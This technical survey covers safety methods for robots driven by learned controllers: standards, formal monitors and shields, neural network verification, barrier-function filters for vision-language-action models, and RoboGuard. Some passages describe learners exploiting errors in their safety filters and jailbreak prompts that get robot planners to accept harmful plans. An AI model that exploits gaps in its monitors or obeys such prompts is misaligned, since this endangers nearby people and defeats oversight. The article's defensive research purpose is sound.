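The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, came out in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation, including fences, sensors and the task. The new edition is more explicit about how reliable each safety function must be, adds cybersecurity requirements, and includes rules for people and robots sharing a workspace that were previously in a separate document.

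Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a robot: cutting the power at once, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping under control with the power still on. All three can work for an arm bolted to the floor, since its brakes hold it in place. A standing humanoid falls over if its power is cut. Keeping the power on prevents the fall only if the balance controller still works, and that controller may be what set off the alarm. The balance controller therefore becomes a safety component, and its maker has to supply the same kind of evidence for it as for a brake.

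In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. International standards often take about three years to write. Without a standard, each manufacturer has to make its own case that its robot's way of stopping is safe enough, or keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces an older directive and applies from January 20, 2027. It generally requires an emergency stop, except on machines where one would not reduce the risk. The maker of a walking robot might use this exception but would still have to deal with the danger in another way.

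The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This gives manufacturers a reason to use the Simplex architecture, because a learned program that only chooses the robot's movements may fall outside the rule if a conventional monitor and brake provide the safety function. A learned person detector that triggers the brake is much more likely to fall under it, though manufacturers can dispute whether a network that stops learning before it is sold counts as self-evolving.

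## Can a learned controller be verified, or only supervised?

Supervising a neural network with a monitor and a fallback controller gives the same guarantee whether the network is good or terrible. The alternative is to prove properties of the network itself before it controls anything. Researchers have tried both, mostly on simulated cars and aircraft. Supervision works for networks of any size, but proofs about the network itself have so far worked only for small ones.

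### Learning behind a proved monitor

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. It learns partly from mistakes, and on a real car some mistakes are crashes. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, describe a method called *justified speculative control*, which uses ModelPlex monitors to restrict what the program may try. In each control cycle:

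1. The plant monitor checks whether the machine's last movement fits the proved model.
2. If it does, the controller monitor removes every action that the model does not allow, and the learner picks one of the others.
3. If it does not, the learner may pick any action at all.

The third step is the "speculative" part. If the model is wrong, an action it forbids might be the one that prevents an accident.

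Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the machine reaches while learning is safe, no matter which actions the learner chooses. After training, an engineer can extract the learned *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to each state. The guarantee covers this policy only if the engineer also supplies a fallback policy known to be safe.

They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. One learner had the monitors and one did not. After 100,000 training steps, each policy ran from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was still avoidable:

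| Outcome | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell so far behind that it lost the lead car | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The paper's table shows that the monitored learner fell behind more than five times as often as the unmonitored one, although the text says it did so less often. The safety property doesn't require the car to keep up. The monitored policy still followed steadily from more starting states than the unmonitored one. But the unmonitored learner crashed from 82% of its starting states, which makes it a weak baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how much the monitors would hinder a competent driver.

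### When the model is wrong

In a second experiment, the simulator sometimes moved the cars two units closer together, which the model does not allow. When this happened with 5% probability, the monitored policies crashed from between 3 and 7 of the 12,848 starting states, depending on how long they had trained. In another comparison, crashes rose from 3 to 41 as the probability rose from 5% to 50%. Rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model reduced crashes at 50% from 41 to 34.

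These results are encouraging, but no theorem supports them. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) acknowledge that earlier methods, including their own, give no formal guarantee once the model's assumptions fail. They instead start with several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The machine discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it, and takes only actions that all the remaining candidates allow.

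Suppose the ground robot's brakes deliver either 1 or 2 m/s², and nobody knows which. At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs 1.44 m to accelerate safely under the weak-brake model and 0.80 m under the strong-brake model, so it first requires 1.44 m. Once it first brakes and slows at 2 m/s², it can discard the weak-brake model and use the smaller margin. One version of the algorithm favors actions that rule out candidate models. If the floor is icy and the brakes deliver 0.5 m/s², neither model is right and the guarantee fails as before.

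### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a computer to derive the safety filter. An engineer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, which can express conditions about order and time, and supplies a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. The computer treats the machine's operation as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model permits, and finds the states from which the machine can obey the rules forever. The filter, called a *shield*, allows only actions that keep the machine in those states.

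One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 liters before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 liters. Within these limits, the learner can look for the water level that uses the least energy.

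Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rules hold as long as the environment stays within the coarse model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the action could lead, in some environment that fits the model, to a violation that no later action can reliably prevent. The guarantee no longer holds if water flows in at 3 liters per second, which the model doesn't allow. The computer counts any departure from the model as a win for the machine, so it plans no response to one.

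Shielding hardly hurt the learner's performance in their tests. In a simple driving simulation, the learner without a shield still crashed at the end of training, while the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, the shield enforced rules about when to surface without changing the learner's performance.

In the Seaquest test, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to get these quantities some other way. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it a major drawback that methods with formal guarantees learn only from handcrafted lists of such quantities. A robot that learns from camera images needs another way to give its shield the positions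 of obstacles.

### Does the learner come to rely on its filter?

A learner trained with a shield can keep proposing unsafe actions, and in one common design it almost certainly will. When the shield replaces an unsafe action in that design, the learner credits the action it proposed with the reward from the safe replacement, so it has no reason to stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe actions may then be part of the best policy. Engineers can instead punish the learner for each unsafe proposal, but this doesn't guarantee that such actions disappear. Punishment also reduced performance in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, where a robot had to visit two places while avoiding a moving opponent. Only a shielded learner without punishment found the best path.

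So the shield has to stay on after training. Even if it rarely intervened during the last week of tests, the network may never have learned to avoid the wall.

A learned controller can also exploit errors in the filter. Suppose the filter is designed for a ground robot that brakes at 2 m/s², but the robot brakes at only 1.7 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, the filter lets the robot accelerate whenever it is more than 0.80 m from the wall, though it needs 0.91 m to do so safely. A cautious program that slows down two meters from the wall never enters this 11 cm strip. A learner rewarded for speed tends to accelerate until the filter stops it, so it will enter the strip often. If it accelerates at 0.80 m, it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

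Whether training corrects this depends on where it happens. On the real robot, the learner would crash and lose reward. In a simulator that also assumes 2 m/s², it would never crash, and the habit would carry over to the real robot. The published experiments do not show how serious this is. Fulton and Platzer used random disturbances, so they did not test whether a learner learns to enter the states in which its filter is wrong. An engineer should probably assume that it does, and measure the filter's errors near its limits, where a trained policy spends much of its time.

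### What Reluplex proved

Researchers who analyze networks directly have often used ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its advisories are a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict". Its score table takes more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, developers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 MB.

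Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 internal units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units output zero, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyze. But with 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and positive outputs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that looks for an input that violates a stated property, without trying most combinations of active and inactive ReLU units. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the search into two cases only when repairs to the same unit keep failing. If no case contains a violation, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

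The team checked ten properties. One was that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Six properties held on every network tested. Another held on 41 of 45 networks, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on the only network it tested for an eighth property. The remaining two failed. The team judged one failure acceptable, while the other exposed a disagreement with the original table that called for retraining. The tool used rounded arithmetic for speed, so strictly speaking its results are not yet proofs.

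### From one output to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output of a network. A flight involves a sequence of outputs, and each turn changes the inputs that the network receives a second later. The Reluplex paper leaves to future work whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) took up that question under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The method starts from a collision and works backward one second at a time, looking for earlier states from which the networks' advice leads to it. To keep the number of states finite, it rounds positions, speeds and angles to a grid before running the networks. If the search reaches a point where the aircraft are still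 out of range of each other, about 10 nautical miles apart, the method replays the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

The search found collisions in under a minute. In one, a slow aircraft turns as soon as a fast intruder comes within range but can't get out of the way in time. In another, more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks order a turn back into it. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

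Proving a property of the network therefore doesn't prove that the flight is safe. Throughout the slow aircraft's encounter, the network can order a turn whenever the intruder approaches and the two can still collide, because the outcome also depends on the aircraft's speed and how fast it turns.

Random testing finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When both aircraft were at the same height, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the height difference was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

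They did prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners normally cruise. They found another collision at 964 feet per second. The proof applies to networks with rounded inputs and checks for collisions only once a second. A manufacturer could program the aircraft's software to round the inputs in the same way. The networks then amount to a very large table. The method works for networks of any size or design because it only has to run them.

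### Proving that a network obeys a verified rule

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, combine a proof about the physics with an analysis of the network. They start with a family of controllers that someone has already proved safe in dL. From that proof they take the invariant J and the controller monitor C, and they then show that the network satisfies

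J → C

for every input. In the ground robot's case, J says that the distance to the wall exceeds the braking distance. C says that the network either brakes fully or has enough room for a full cycle of acceleration. If the formula holds for all distances and speeds, the network never issues a command that the monitor would reject. The engineer has in effect run the monitor on every possible state in advance. The safety theorem then covers the network for unlimited time, though a plant monitor is still useful.

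C contains terms such as v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the nonlinear terms with straight lines, split the problem into linear pieces and check every apparent violation against the exact formula. In their aircraft example, expanding the condition directly could have produced 39 trillion problems, but their method produced about 19,000.

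That example uses networks that imitate the vertical version of ACAS X, and the condition comes from the regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe. With the intruder in level flight, two of the eight networks passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one case, the network reverses an aircraft's order from a climb to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When the team also allowed intruders to climb or descend, it found counterexamples for the two networks that had passed.

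As with the score table, some of these violations may be false alarms, but developers can use them to see exactly where to retrain the network or add a fallback. In another test, the team trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its range, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) continues this line of work with a network that controls a car.

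### A network that fails where it matters

Genin, Papusha and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University trained a small network with reinforcement learning to see whether neural collision avoidance could be verified even in principle. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* describes a simplified game in which two aircraft fly toward each other at equal horizontal speed. The intruder tries to cause a collision by climbing or descending. The network controls the other aircraft, which can accelerate vertically a third faster than the intruder and so has an advantage if it acts in time.

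The team divided all combinations of height difference, relative vertical speed and remaining time into 23.2 million cells. About 185,000 of these are *critical*, meaning that the right action still avoids the intruder but a wrong one may not. In the rest, the next decision does not determine whether the aircraft survives. If the network acts correctly in every critical cell, there can be no collision.

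The network passed in 21,400 critical cells, or 11.6%. In over 90% of the others, the verifier found a specific state in which the network's action failed the test, so about four in five of all critical cells contain a known failure. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the team approximated the required acceleration cautiously in each cell.

Yet only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell. In the other 90%, even a network that could not handle an emergency would have looked safe. The rarity of emergencies may also help explain the failures, since a network trained on few emergencies has little chance to learn to handle them. But it also means that a monitor would rarely have to intervene, which makes this network a good candidate for supervision.

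### How large a network can engineers verify?

The published proofs and searches cover small networks with few inputs:

| Work | Internal units per network | Quantities that vary | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reluplex* | 300 | 5 | One output |
| Bak and Tran | 300 | 5 | A whole encounter, with rounded inputs |
| Genin and colleagues | 32 | 3 | A whole encounter |
| Teuber and colleagues | 270 | 3 | Unlimited time |

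The ARCH-COMP competition has a category for neural networks that control machines. According to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), four tools worked on 12 problems this year. Such tools usually analyze the machine's behavior over a fixed time, which Teuber and colleagues put at seconds rather than minutes or hours.

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers, includes the ACAS Xu networks among its test problems, and some verifiers can handle much larger networks, with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. These verifiers typically prove *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the output. Teuber and colleagues point out that this covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A robot needs a guarantee for every situation in its operating domain. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues considered their 270 units to be at the frontier for that kind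 of guarantee.

VLA models are far beyond this range. OpenVLA, an openly published model from 2024, has about 7 billion learned numbers, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. Faster computers alone will not bring VLA models within it, because in the worst case each additional ReLU can double the work. Bak and Tran's rounding works for networks of any size, but it does not help here because there are too many possible inputs to run. OpenVLA's input images measure 224 by 224 pixels, so even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible images.

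Another obstacle besides size is that the condition J → C refers to distances and speeds. These are inputs of the ACAS networks but not of a VLA model, and no formula defines which camera images show a wall 0.80 m away. Learned low-level controllers are better candidates for verification because they receive joint positions and speeds, which have a clear physical meaning. But a humanoid has dozens of joints, while the aircraft examples had at most five varying quantities.

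## What is guaranteed when a foundation model controls a robot?

Since nobody can yet verify a whole VLA model, researchers leave the model as it is and put a safety filter between it and the motors. Most of these filters use the control barrier functions described earlier. The new difficulty is that the filter has to find obstacles in camera images and distinguish them from objects the robot needs to touch. For example, a robot that fetches a bowl has to touch the bowl but not the glass next to it.

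The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts common to VLA models. A visual encoder turns the image into numbers, a language model combines these with the written instruction, and an action decoder produces commands, such as a velocity for the robot's hand. Most VLA models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Many produce several commands at a time, so the robot may move for half a second before the model processes a new image.

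### From camera image to adjusted command

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present a filter for robot arms called AEGIS, which they describe as the first to combine barrier functions with VLA models. It works in six steps:

1. Two cameras record the scene in color and depth. The filter assumes that the depth readings are correct and that the cameras are exactly where the software places them.
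2. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton". Only measurements support this step. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, used a similar step and found that it made the filter guard the wrong object in 6 of 624 simulated episodes.
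3. A detector finds the named object in the image, and the software converts the depth readings there into points in space. To remove stray readings, it deletes the 20% of points farthest from the middle and keeps the largest cluster of the rest. The accuracy of this step is also a matter of measurement. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the center of the resulting shape was typically about 2 cm off.
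4. The software computes the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened sphere) around these points. The mathematics guarantees that the ellipsoid contains the points. The filter assumes that it also contains the whole object.
5. A second ellipsoid surrounds the hand. If h is the gap between the two, the filter allows only commands with h′ ≥ −10h. At a gap of 5 cm the hand may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 1 cm at up to 0.1 m/s. A theorem guarantees that the ellipsoids never overlap if the hand starts outside the obstacle and its motion always obeys this limit.
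6. A quadratic program picks the allowed command closest to the one from the VLA model, which takes about 0.36 ms. The filter assumes that the arm then moves as commanded.

Hu and colleagues combine these steps to prove that the hand never collides with the obstacle if the scene assessment is accurate, the point filtering is precise and the representation is complete, so that the two ellipsoids strictly enclose the obstacle and the hand. Their theorem covers only one obstacle and does not cover the rest of the arm.

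The third step can make the theorem's main condition false. On a tall bottle, the points farthest from the middle are at the neck and the base. If the software deletes them, the ellipsoid fits the remaining points perfectly, but the neck may stick out of it.

Timing is less of a problem than for the ground robot. The filter runs 20 times a second, so a hand approaching at the highest allowed speed halves the gap in each cycle and never closes it. But this works only if the arm reaches each new speed almost instantly.

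### What the benchmark shows

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tabletop tasks with an added obstacle, either near the target object or in the arm's path. They ran 1,600 episodes with π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence. The arm avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes without a filter and in 68.9% with AEGIS.

Task success also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because an arm that knocks over an obstacle often blocks its own way to the target. But in the group of longer tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

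The averages hide large differences between scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for each scene. In one group of eight scenes, AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of episodes, depending on the scene. The average would therefore overstate the protection a user gets in a kitchen that resembles the worst scene.

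Hu and colleagues blame the remaining collisions on perception errors and on the unguarded parts of the arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan's measurements suggest that these are only part of the explanation. With a filter that guarded only the hand, 31.3% of episodes with a stationary obstacle ended in a collision. The rate fell to 21.9% when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and position from the simulator, and to 14.4% when it also guarded the wrist and forearm.

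About one episode in seven counted as a collision despite perfect perception. The elbow and upper arm were unguarded, and the arm's links did not move exactly as the filter's equations predicted. The benchmark is also strict, since it counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves more than 1 mm, even if another object pushed it.

### Five filters compared

Later filters change the source of the obstacle data and how much of the arm they protect. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter follows AEGIS's steps but guards the hand, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. It also tracks the obstacle's movement in the camera image and shifts the obstacle's ellipsoid to match.

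In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify the target object from inside the VLA model. They found an attention head, a component that weights different parts of the image, which concentrates on the object the model is about to handle. Their filter, KNOWS, reads this head in every cycle and treats all other objects as obstacles. If no object clearly gets the most attention, it treats every object as an obstacle.

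Reading the attention head takes under 1 ms, but doing so makes the filter depend on the model it supervises. If the model mistakes a vase for a cup and reaches for it, KNOWS will probably remove the vase from its list of obstacles.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, avoid the need to name obstacles. Their software divides the space around the robot into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark each cell as free or occupied. It then computes h by solving Poisson's equation,

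∇²h = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface,

where f is negative. The solution behaves like the temperature in a heated room in which every obstacle's surface stays at 0 degrees. It is positive in free space and falls smoothly to zero at each surface.

The filter applies the barrier inequality at many points on the arm. To cover the rest of the arm's surface, the software enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between points. When the hand picks something up, the filter adds points for the held object.

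*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents the fifth filter, which combines the barrier limit with a detour around the obstacle.

| Filter | Source of the obstacle's shape | Protected parts | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, Hu and colleagues | Vision-language model, detector and depth cameras, once at the start | Hand | No collision between the hand and one obstacle, if the ellipsoids enclose both |
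| KNOWS, Park and colleagues | Image segmentation and depth cameras, updated every cycle | Hand | No collision theorem; the team calls h a practical safety margin |
| Multi-link filter, Agarwal and Raghunathan | As in AEGIS, then tracked in the image | Hand, wrist, forearm | Only a stationary obstacle, exact data and continuous control |
| VLPSA, Wilkinson and colleagues | Map of occupied space from depth sensors | Whole arm and held object | No collision, if the map contains every obstacle and the held object does not slip |
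| Route-guided repair, Park and colleagues | Enlarged ellipsoids; the paper does not say how it measures them | Hand | No theorem of its own |

All five teams used π0.5 and a version of SafeLIBERO. The next table gives the percentage of simulated episodes with a collision and with a completed task:

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions without → with filter | Success without → with filter | Real robot |
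|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Stationary | 82.9 → 31.1 | 57.8 → 67.5 | Demonstrations, no rates |
| KNOWS | Moving | 76.3 → 26.9 | 69.4 → 69.1 | None |
| Multi-link filter | Moving, plus one stationary case | 65.6 → 27.3 | 62.9 → 61.4 | Contact in 3 of 16 runs, against 11 of 16 without |
| VLPSA | Stationary | 76.9 → 8.8 | 49.1 → 55.5 | Demonstrations, no rates |
| Route-guided repair | Stationary | 35.3 → 30.9, compared with AEGIS | 62.8 → 65.0, compared with AEGIS | None |

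The rows are not directly comparable because the teams defined collisions differently and used different obstacles. When Wilkinson and colleagues reran AEGIS under their own rules, VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS (8.8% against 27.0%) but completed fewer tasks (55.5% against 68.1%). The two succeeded without a collision in about the same share of episodes.

When obstacles move, keeping their positions up to date matters more than measuring them accurately at the start. Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. With that filter, the robot collided in 70.8% of episodes, almost as often as with no filter.

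The filters also differ in what they do when no command satisfies every limit. KNOWS stops the hand, which doesn't help if the obstacle is moving toward it. The multi-link filter carries out the VLA model's original command and records the event. Neither filter has the kind of verified fallback controller that the Simplex architecture requires. Agarwal and Raghunathan acknowledge this and treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

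VLPSA has the strongest theorem of the five, but its conditions are demanding. One is that the held object touches nothing when the grasp begins. Objects normally rest on a table when the robot picks them up, so the condition is false and the filter can only steer the object back toward the safe region. On the real robot, the software also clears the target's surroundings from the map so that the hand can reach the target, which would presumably remove a person's finger there too.

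Some researchers check commands with a trained network instead of geometry. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reject bad commands before the robot carries them out. It let through 2% of the invalid commands in a test set and raised average task success from 30.8% to 37.6%. No theorem guarantees that the network will reject bad commands. The "invalid" labels also came largely from another network's estimate of how much a command would help the task, so the 2% does not measure how often the network let through commands that would cause accidents.

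### Safe actions that lead nowhere

A barrier filter checks only the next movement. Suppose a box stands between a robot's hand and a bowl. The VLA model commands the hand to move forward, the filter removes the forward part of the command, and this repeats every cycle. The hand hovers in front of the box until time runs out.

Robots often stay safe but fail their task. With the multi-link filter, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided a stationary obstacle but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Many of these episodes would otherwise have ended in a collision, so the filter improved safety without getting the task done.

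The filter can also push the arm into positions that were not in the model's training data. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the hand unusually high to avoid an obstacle, and the model's commands then became erratic.

Route-guided repair tries to lead the arm around the obstacle. It adds up the VLA model's next few commands to predict the hand's path. If an obstacle blocks that path, the software plans one detour to the left and one to the right, and scores them for clearance, progress and length. The quadratic program then looks for a command close to both the VLA model's command and the higher-scoring detour. The command must still satisfy the barrier inequality.

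The evidence for this method is weak. Park and colleagues' percentages correspond to the arm finishing safely in 159 of 320 episodes with route guidance and 151 of 320 with AEGIS. A difference of eight episodes could easily be due to chance.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safe dead end* as an action that passes the safety check but leaves the robot no chance of completing its task safely if the same VLA model stays in control. Another controller might still complete the task safely.

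A dead end need not lead to an accident. What the robot loses is liveness, since it can no longer reach its goal safely.

Nguyen and colleagues also derive how a robot should ideally choose. In the simplest case, it weights each possible action a by

π(a) × S(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the VLA model gives the action and S(a) is the probability of finishing safely after it. Suppose the model gives 70% to driving straight ahead, which leads to a dead end, and 30% to turning left, after which it finishes safely half the time. The weights are 0.7 × 0 = 0 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the robot should turn left.

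No robot can calculate S(a) exactly while it operates, so a method called VICS-G approximates it. VICS-G usually leaves the model's action unchanged and intervenes mainly when the model repeats an action that has just failed or caused a collision. When it intervenes, it scores up to 13 candidate actions by the model's preference, the risk of the next movement and a rough estimate of what will remain possible afterward. If no replacement qualifies, the robot carries out the original action.

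They tested VICS-G in simulated homes on three tasks: picking up an object, finding one and fetching one. Each task used two versions of a VLA model, one of them with extra safety training. The safety cost in the table is a running total of penalties for unsafe events such as collisions, averaged over episodes:

| Task | VLA model | Safety cost without → with VICS-G | Reduction | Tasks completed without → with |
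|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | Standard | 1.656 → 1.625 | 1.9% | 143 → 143 of 160 |
| Pick up | Safety-trained | 0.400 → 0.344 | 14.1% | 148 → 149 of 160 |
| Find | Standard | 7.965 → 3.385 | 57.5% | 156 → 151 of 200 |
| Find | Safety-trained | 1.120 → 0.855 | 23.7% | 170 → 170 of 200 |
| Fetch | Standard | 15.052 → 10.779 | 28.4% | 84 → 88 of 172 |
| Fetch | Safety-trained | 3.465 → 3.006 | 13.3% | 98 → 96 of 172 |

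Safety cost fell in all six settings, by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unfiltered model's. The success rate matters because a robot can lower its safety cost by stopping before it finishes the task. A comparison method that checked only the next movement reduced safety cost by 36% to 88%, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points.

These results show an improvement in safety but do not guarantee it. In the standard fetching task, the average episode still had a safety cost of almost 11. The smallest reduction, 1.9%, amounts to five fewer violations in 160 episodes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their method finds the best available action under certain conditions, including an accurate score, but they do not claim that VICS-G's score is accurate enough. An action that leads to a dead end also goes straight to the robot if it doesn't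 trigger an intervention.

It is unclear how much the estimate of the future contributes. Removing only the estimate from VICS-G raised costs in four settings, but in the standard finding task it lowered costs and raised success by three points. Much of the benefit may come from the simpler rule of not repeating a failed action. VICS-G also uses penalties and distances from the simulator, which a real robot would have to measure.

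Simulating the future directly may work better. In a small extra experiment, the software tried up to three actions in a copy of the simulation, four times each, at one point in the episode. It then completed 52 of 172 fetching tasks without any safety penalty, up from 48. A physical robot would need a good enough simulation of its surroundings to do the same.

### Written rules for language models that plan

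A language model that plans picks from a list of ready-made actions, so engineers can write safety rules about the actions themselves. They often use temporal logic, the notation that shields also use. For example,

G ¬goto(region_2)

means "never go to region 2", where G stands for "always" and ¬ for "not".

The difficulty is getting from "do not harm people" to such a formula. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe earlier systems in which people had to list the formulas by hand, which doesn't work in a building the designers have never visited. In their own system, RoboGuard, a language model writes them:

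1. The designer supplies general rules in plain English and a description of the robot's actions.
2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places and objects.
3. A second language model, separate from the planner, reads the rules and the map and writes the formulas. It never receives the user's request, so a malicious user cannot talk it into anything.
4. Ordinary software turns the formulas into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states, and runs the plan through it one action at a time. If the plan breaks a formula, the software substitutes behavior that satisfies the formulas.

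The theorem covers only the last step, guaranteeing that the output plan satisfies the formulas whatever the planner proposes. Whether the formulas express "do not harm people" depends on the language model in the third step, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on that model.

The tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone. When an attacker used prompts designed to get around the planner's training, the unguarded robot accepted the unsafe plan in 92.3% of cases. RoboGuard reduced the rate to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could also see its internal state. All the harmless tasks still worked.

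On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. Zero successes in 35 attacks is still consistent with RoboGuard failing up to about 8% of the time.

The remaining failures came from the translation. In some scenes, the language model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. When the team stopped it from reasoning step by step before writing the formulas, successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. The theorem held in all of these tests. RoboGuard used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model would probably translate better.

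The guarantee also relies on the map being correct. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard at first allowed the robot to explore, because the map contained no people. It wrote a formula to protect the person only after the robot had found one. If the robot's cameras had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no formula forbidding the collision.

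The third is the software that carries out each action. The automaton checks only the command "goto", so something else has to keep the robot from hitting anyone on the way. Ravichandran and colleagues note that temporal logic may be the wrong tool where the robot's physical motion is critical to safety.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) works out when such a check prevents harm, for language models that operate software. Every action must pass through the check, and the system must handle actions one at a time so that the check uses the actual history. The check must reject every unsafe action, and a rejection must stop the action. For a robot, this means that the planner must be able to reach the motors only through the check.

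### Clearing a desk

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to clear a desk that holds a laptop, a vase and an open cup of water. The cup belongs on a tray at the far end. A VLA model controls the arm, and a filter like AEGIS, extended to all detected objects, guards the hand and whatever it holds. The detector finds the laptop but misses the vase.

The hand moves toward the cup at 0.3 m/s. It is 40 cm from the laptop and 6 cm from the vase, which is not on the filter's list. The filter allows the hand to approach the laptop at up to 10 × 0.40 = 4 m/s, so it passes the command unchanged. The hand covers 1.5 cm per cycle and hits the vase after four cycles, even though the filter calculated an h well above zero in each of them. If the vase had been on the list, the filter would have begun to slow the hand at a distance of 3 cm.

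The theorem doesn't rule out this accident, because it assumes that the detector finds the obstacles. A filter like VLPSA would be more likely to avoid the vase, because its sensors only have to register that something occupies the space, not recognize it as a vase. But it would also miss a vase hidden behind the laptop's screen or made of glass that the depth sensors don't detect. Wilkinson and colleagues say that their filter cannot protect an obstacle that the sensors never observe.

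Now suppose the arm has picked up the cup and carries it 20 cm above the keyboard. Nothing is about to collide, so the filter would not intervene to prevent a spill, even with perfect sensors. The filter could even cause one, because AEGIS can turn the hand as well as move it, and the quadratic program computes the smallest change to the command, whether or not that change tilts the cup.

A vision-language model could make the filter more cautious around some objects than others. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) does this for a wheeled robot. A model converts the camera image into a caution score between 0 and 1, which changes how quickly the robot may approach. With identical geometry, the robot left 0.405 m more clearance around a person than around a harmless object. In the paper's equations,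 the robot stays out of the obstacle whatever the score is, so a bad score reduces clearance but doesn't invalidate the barrier. On the desk, though, a high score for the laptop would only slow the cup's approach, and the arm could still carry the cup over the keyboard.

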